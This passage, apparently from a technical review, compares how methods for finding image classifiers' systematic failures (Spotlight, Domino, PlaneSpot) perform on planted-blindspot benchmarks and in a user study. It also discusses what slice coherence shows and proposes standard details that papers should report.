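Every method did much worse on COCO than on artificial images, even though its thresholds were looser. Plumb and colleagues warn against treating the rates on artificial images as estimates for realistic data. Rates were higher on OpenImages than on COCO, but OpenImages had a lower coverage threshold and no blindspot as specific as "elephants with people", so the higher rates don't mean that its blindspots were easier to find.

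### Why Spotlight and Domino change places

Spotlight was 15 points ahead of Domino on artificial images and 24 points behind it on COCO. The main suspected cause is Domino's use of CLIP, which was trained on photographs and captions from the web. CLIP is good at recognising that two photographs both show an elephant, but probably less good at distinguishing striped squares from plain ones.

Plumb and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing CLIP's representation in Domino with the classifier's own and leaving the clustering unchanged. On artificial images, Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's 0.79. Domino's disadvantage on those images therefore came from the representation rather than the clustering.

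The test doesn't explain why Spotlight did so badly on COCO, because the researchers ran it only on artificial images. The choice of representation may explain part of it. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark, with trained models on photographs, replacing CLIP's representation with the classifier's own lowered Domino's precision-at-10 by nearly 15 points. The drop was much smaller on correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a misleading feature has to represent that feature. But CLIP can't be the whole explanation, because PlaneSpot uses the classifier's own representation and did best on COCO, and Spotlight nearly matched Domino on OpenImages.

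Some of Spotlight's failures come from its search. On artificial images, an average of 13% of the images in the blindspots it missed were in none of the groups it returned. The figure was zero for Domino and PlaneSpot, which assign every image to a cluster.

### The number and kind of planted errors

All the methods found a smaller share of the blindspots when a model had more of them, partly because they often merged several blindspots into one group. In tests on artificial images, when PlaneSpot missed a blindspot, an average of 57% of that blindspot's images were in a merged group. Plumb and colleagues examined PlaneSpot's flat map for ten models with especially frequent merging. In eight of them, the blindspots were clearly separate on the map, so the merging came from the clustering rather than the representation.

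The number of blindspots can also change which method looks best. On COCO, Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a model had a single broad blindspot, such as "zebras", but PlaneSpot did better when a model had several. Plumb and colleagues point out that most earlier evaluations, including Domino's, planted only one error per model. Those evaluations may have been too optimistic and may have favoured Domino.

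When the researchers planted more blindspots in a COCO model, it was less likely to learn the specific ones. Specific blindspots made up 54% of those learned when there was one per model, but 40% when there were three. A simple comparison would have mixed the effects of number and specificity, so the researchers trained one further set of models in which only the number varied and another in which only the specificity varied. Having more blindspots and having more specific ones each made discovery harder.

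The way blindspots are planted also affects whether models learn them. Giving every image in a blindspot the wrong label worked for all the artificial-image models, but real data is unlikely to be mislabelled this way. When the researchers flipped each label with a probability of 50%, only 36 of 50 models learned the intended blindspots. At 30%, the highest noise rate in Domino's benchmark, only 5 did. When they left the blindspot images out of training, none of the models failed on them, presumably because a square is easy to recognise even in an unfamiliar combination.

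The planted errors in SpotCheck create a performance gap of almost 100 points, compared with the 10 points required in Domino's benchmark. They may also suit methods that use the classifier's own representation. A classifier that gives the wrong answer for every blue striped square with orange text, and the right answer for other squares, must distinguish the two groups. A classifier that fails on a group because it has seen few examples of it may not represent that group as clearly. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted blindspots differ from natural ones in ways that affect the results.

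Finally, the scores depend on how well the researchers tuned each method. On the tuning set, Barlow's discovery rate was 0.07 when its decision trees had a maximum depth of three, as in the original version, and 0.48 when the maximum was eleven. Spotlight's rate varied between 0.48 and 0.88 depending on the minimum size of a region. Researchers can choose the best setting on a benchmark because they know the model's true blindspots, but a developer with an ordinary model doesn't know them and so can't tune a method this way.

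### What people conclude from a slice

A method's output is useful only if people can draw the right conclusion from it. In 2023, Johnson and colleagues tested whether 15 computer science students with machine learning experience could do so. The model recognised objects in COCO photographs, and the researchers planted no errors in it. For each of five objects, including trains and broccoli, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random sets of misclassified images.

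Each participant saw 20 images from each of 12 slices and, for each slice, described a group on which the model seemed to do badly. Three participants described each slice, which produced 180 descriptions, or hypotheses. To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that fitted it, checked these by eye and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower than on a sample of 100 images of the same object. The researchers found fewer than 15 matching photographs for 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136 to test.

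| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, so the study is good evidence that Domino helps, but it doesn't establish whether PlaneSpot helps or whether Domino is better than PlaneSpot. People who looked at random errors still identified a real weakness about a third of the time, so a few successful examples are weak evidence for a new method.

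The 73% can't be compared with Domino's 38% discovery rate on COCO. The discovery rate is the share of planted failures that the method found, whereas the user study measured the share of people's claims that were true. A method that found one failure out of ten and led everyone to describe it correctly would score 10% on the first measure and 100% on the second. This may partly explain why PlaneSpot was ahead on COCO in the first evaluation and Domino in the second. Another possible reason is that the researchers used CLIP to find the test photographs, which may have slightly favoured Domino because it groups images by CLIP's representation.

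Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For another 30%, all three described different groups. These descriptions can all be correct, since a model can do badly on several overlapping groups, but the group that a paper says a slice represents may depend on who looked at it.

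### Why coherence is not proof

Johnson and colleagues measured a slice's coherence by counting the images that fitted a participant's hypothesis. This count did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. The correlation between coherence and the size of the performance gap was 0.08. The analysis covered only about 85 hypotheses, so a modest relationship is still possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

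The comparison between the two methods supports the same conclusion. Domino and PlaneSpot produced almost equally coherent slices, but 73% of hypotheses were correct for one method and 49% for the other.

Johnson and colleagues think this follows from how the methods work. As in the zebra example, a method that searches for errors may return the few failures from a group that the model usually handles well.

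This weakens papers that use coherence as proof of a systematic error. Johnson and colleagues note that researchers often describe the first few images of each slice themselves without checking whether the model fails on other images that fit the description. d'Eon and colleagues, for example, found a region of faces in profile on which a classifier had high loss. That is a good reason to suspect that the classifier is worse on profiles in general, but confirming this requires testing it on profiles chosen without regard to its errors.

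Such a test can change the description. Earlier researchers had found that an image classifier used the hands holding a tench, a freshwater fish, to recognise it, which suggested that the classifier would fail on photographs of tench without people. Plumb and colleagues collected from the web 40 photographs each of tench in people's hands, in nets and under water. The classifier recognised all 40 fish in hands, 39 in nets and 35 under water. Any weakness seems to concern underwater photographs rather than the absence of people, but with only 40 photographs of each kind, the difference between five errors under water and one in nets could be chance.

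Coherence is still useful because developers can only test a hypothesis they can put into words, and participants found the slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors. But papers that show only that their slices are coherent have shown that their method produces plausible hypotheses, which is a weaker result than finding systematic errors.

### Measures in papers from 2025 and 2026

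Newer papers have kept some of these measures and added others, but results on a shared measure aren't always directly comparable. Liu and colleagues build on Domino's clustering and use precision-at-10, as Eyuboglu and colleagues did in the original Domino paper. For chest X-rays, Liu and colleagues report a precision of 0.57 with images alone when the model relies on a spurious correlation, while Eyuboglu and colleagues reported 0.77 for X-rays from the same hospital collection. The lower figure doesn't show that the method has become worse, because it comes from real classifiers trained on only 1,000 images each, and the 0.77 comes from simulated models.

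Precision also depends on the failing group's share of the test set. Liu and colleagues set that share at 20% of their 300 test images, so ten images drawn at random would have an average precision of 0.20. They report the best of up to five slices, and the best of five random draws would average about 0.35. In Domino's benchmark, a rare slice made up 1% to 10% of its class, so the same precision would be harder to reach. When Liu and colleagues raised the failing group's share to 30% in the noisy-label test, precision improved for every type of input.

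The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute, without clustering. It is a useful comparison because it measures what a developer would get from just looking at the errors.

| Planted failure | Misclassified images, no clustering | Clustering, images only | Clustering, metadata only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Rare slice | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
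| Noisy labels | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

With images alone, clustering doubled the precision for rare slices but made no difference for noisy labels. The method that used metadata reached a precision of 0.91 because the rare slice consisted of X-rays taken from the side, and the metadata record the angle. Its task was easier than that of a method that used only images, so ranking the two by precision would be misleading.

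Liu and colleagues also tried clustering only the misclassified images in each class. In a single preliminary run, precision more than doubled for every type of input except metadata alone. Part of the gain may come from choosing from a smaller pool. With noisy labels, the planted attribute was present in 67% of the errors, while the failing group made up 20% of the test set, so even a random choice from the errors would usually score higher than a random choice from the whole test set.

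Konforti and colleagues introduce a score for deciding which slices to inspect first. One part of it, "misprediction coherence", is high when the members of a slice have the same wrong answer:

misprediction coherence = 1 − (entropy of the wrong answers) ÷ (highest possible entropy)

Entropy is zero if every answer is the same and highest if all classes are equally common. In a two-class task, a slice of 100 errors with the same wrong answer scores 1, a slice split 90 to 10 scores about 0.53, and an even split scores 0. The other part, "semantic compactness", measures how close the slice's members are to its centre in the model's predictions for concepts such as "dark skin". The overall score is the average of the two parts on a common scale, with a reduction for very small slices.

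"Coherence" has at least three meanings in this literature. Eyuboglu and colleagues require a concept that a domain expert would recognise, Johnson and colleagues count the images that fit a person's description, and Konforti and colleagues measure agreement among the wrong answers. A slice could score well on the last measure even if its images had nothing visible in common. That measure is meant for ranking slices, which seems a reasonable use, but it can't establish a performance gap because it is calculated only from misclassified images.

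The 2025 evaluation of GH-ESD used another standard. It is closest to a discovery rate, but it relies on a language model's judgement instead of a count of overlapping images. GH-ESD's results are therefore comparable with those of HiBug2, which was tested in the same way, but not with PlaneSpot's 48% on COCO.

Comparisons within one of these papers are generally more reliable than comparisons between papers, because the methods are tested on the same models and judged by the same criterion. To compare an older method with a newer one, researchers have to run both on the same benchmark. They can do this without agreeing on terms, because Plumb and colleagues have released the code for SpotCheck, and Stanford AI Lab has released 984 of the models from Domino's benchmark with their slices.

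### A shared vocabulary or local terms

The best argument for a shared vocabulary is that it would help researchers find one another's work. A search for "slice discovery" may miss a paper on "blindspot discovery", and a medical team that knows only the term "hidden stratification" may reinvent a method that computer vision researchers have already tested and found to work poorly. Stanford AI Lab describes slice, subgroup, subpopulation and stratum as "largely interchangeable". If so, researchers would lose little by settling on one of them.

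But the terms each field uses also carry information. A radiologist who reads "hidden stratification" learns that the labels may be too coarse, and "subgroup" connects a result to how medical trials report theirs. Safety engineers can't easily give up "failure mode", which has a fixed meaning in international standards. If everyone wrote "slice", authors would have to spell out these details, and some probably wouldn't.

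Even texts that both use the word "slice" may measure underperformance differently. In the Domino paper, Eyuboglu and colleagues compare a slice with all the data outside it. In the Stanford AI Lab article that introduces the same method, a model underperforms on a slice if it does significantly worse there than on the data overall, which includes the slice.

The case for local terms therefore seems stronger, provided that authors mention the common synonyms once so that others can find the paper, and describe what they measured. Whatever word a paper uses, it should state:

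- The group. Readers need to know what counts as one sample, what makes it a member of the group, and whether the correct label is part of the definition.
- The comparison set. This may be the rest of the data, the whole dataset or the rest of one class. The size of the group should be given too, so that readers can convert one gap into another where the measure allows it.
- The margin. A paper should name the performance measure, the smallest gap that counts and the uncertainty of the estimate. It should also give the reason for the margin, because the importance of a gap depends on the use. As Stanford AI Lab points out, a sports broadcaster would care far more than a self-driving car company if a model couldn't recognise racing cars.
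- The coherence test. If people judged coherence, the paper should state who they were, how many images they saw and how often they agreed. If a formula did, the paper should explain what it rewards.
- Data access. Methods may use the correct labels, the model's internal representation, written reports, metadata or another trained network. Authors should also explain how they chose the settings, and whether they needed to know the true slices to do so.
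- How the truth was established. For planted errors, this includes the planting method, the number per model and the gap that resulted. For natural errors, it includes who listed the weaknesses, or how the researchers tested each description on further data.

These details fit in a short paragraph. For PlaneSpot's 48% on COCO, it might read: "Each blindspot is a set of images containing one kind of object, sometimes limited to those with or without a second object. The model's recall is at least 20 points lower on the blindspot than on other images. We planted one to three blindspots per model by mislabelling training images, and excluded models that did not learn them. Object labels define the blindspots, so we did not test coherence separately. PlaneSpot used the labelled test images and the model's internal representation. We counted a blindspot as found if at least half of its images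 fell in groups where at least half the images belonged to that blindspot."
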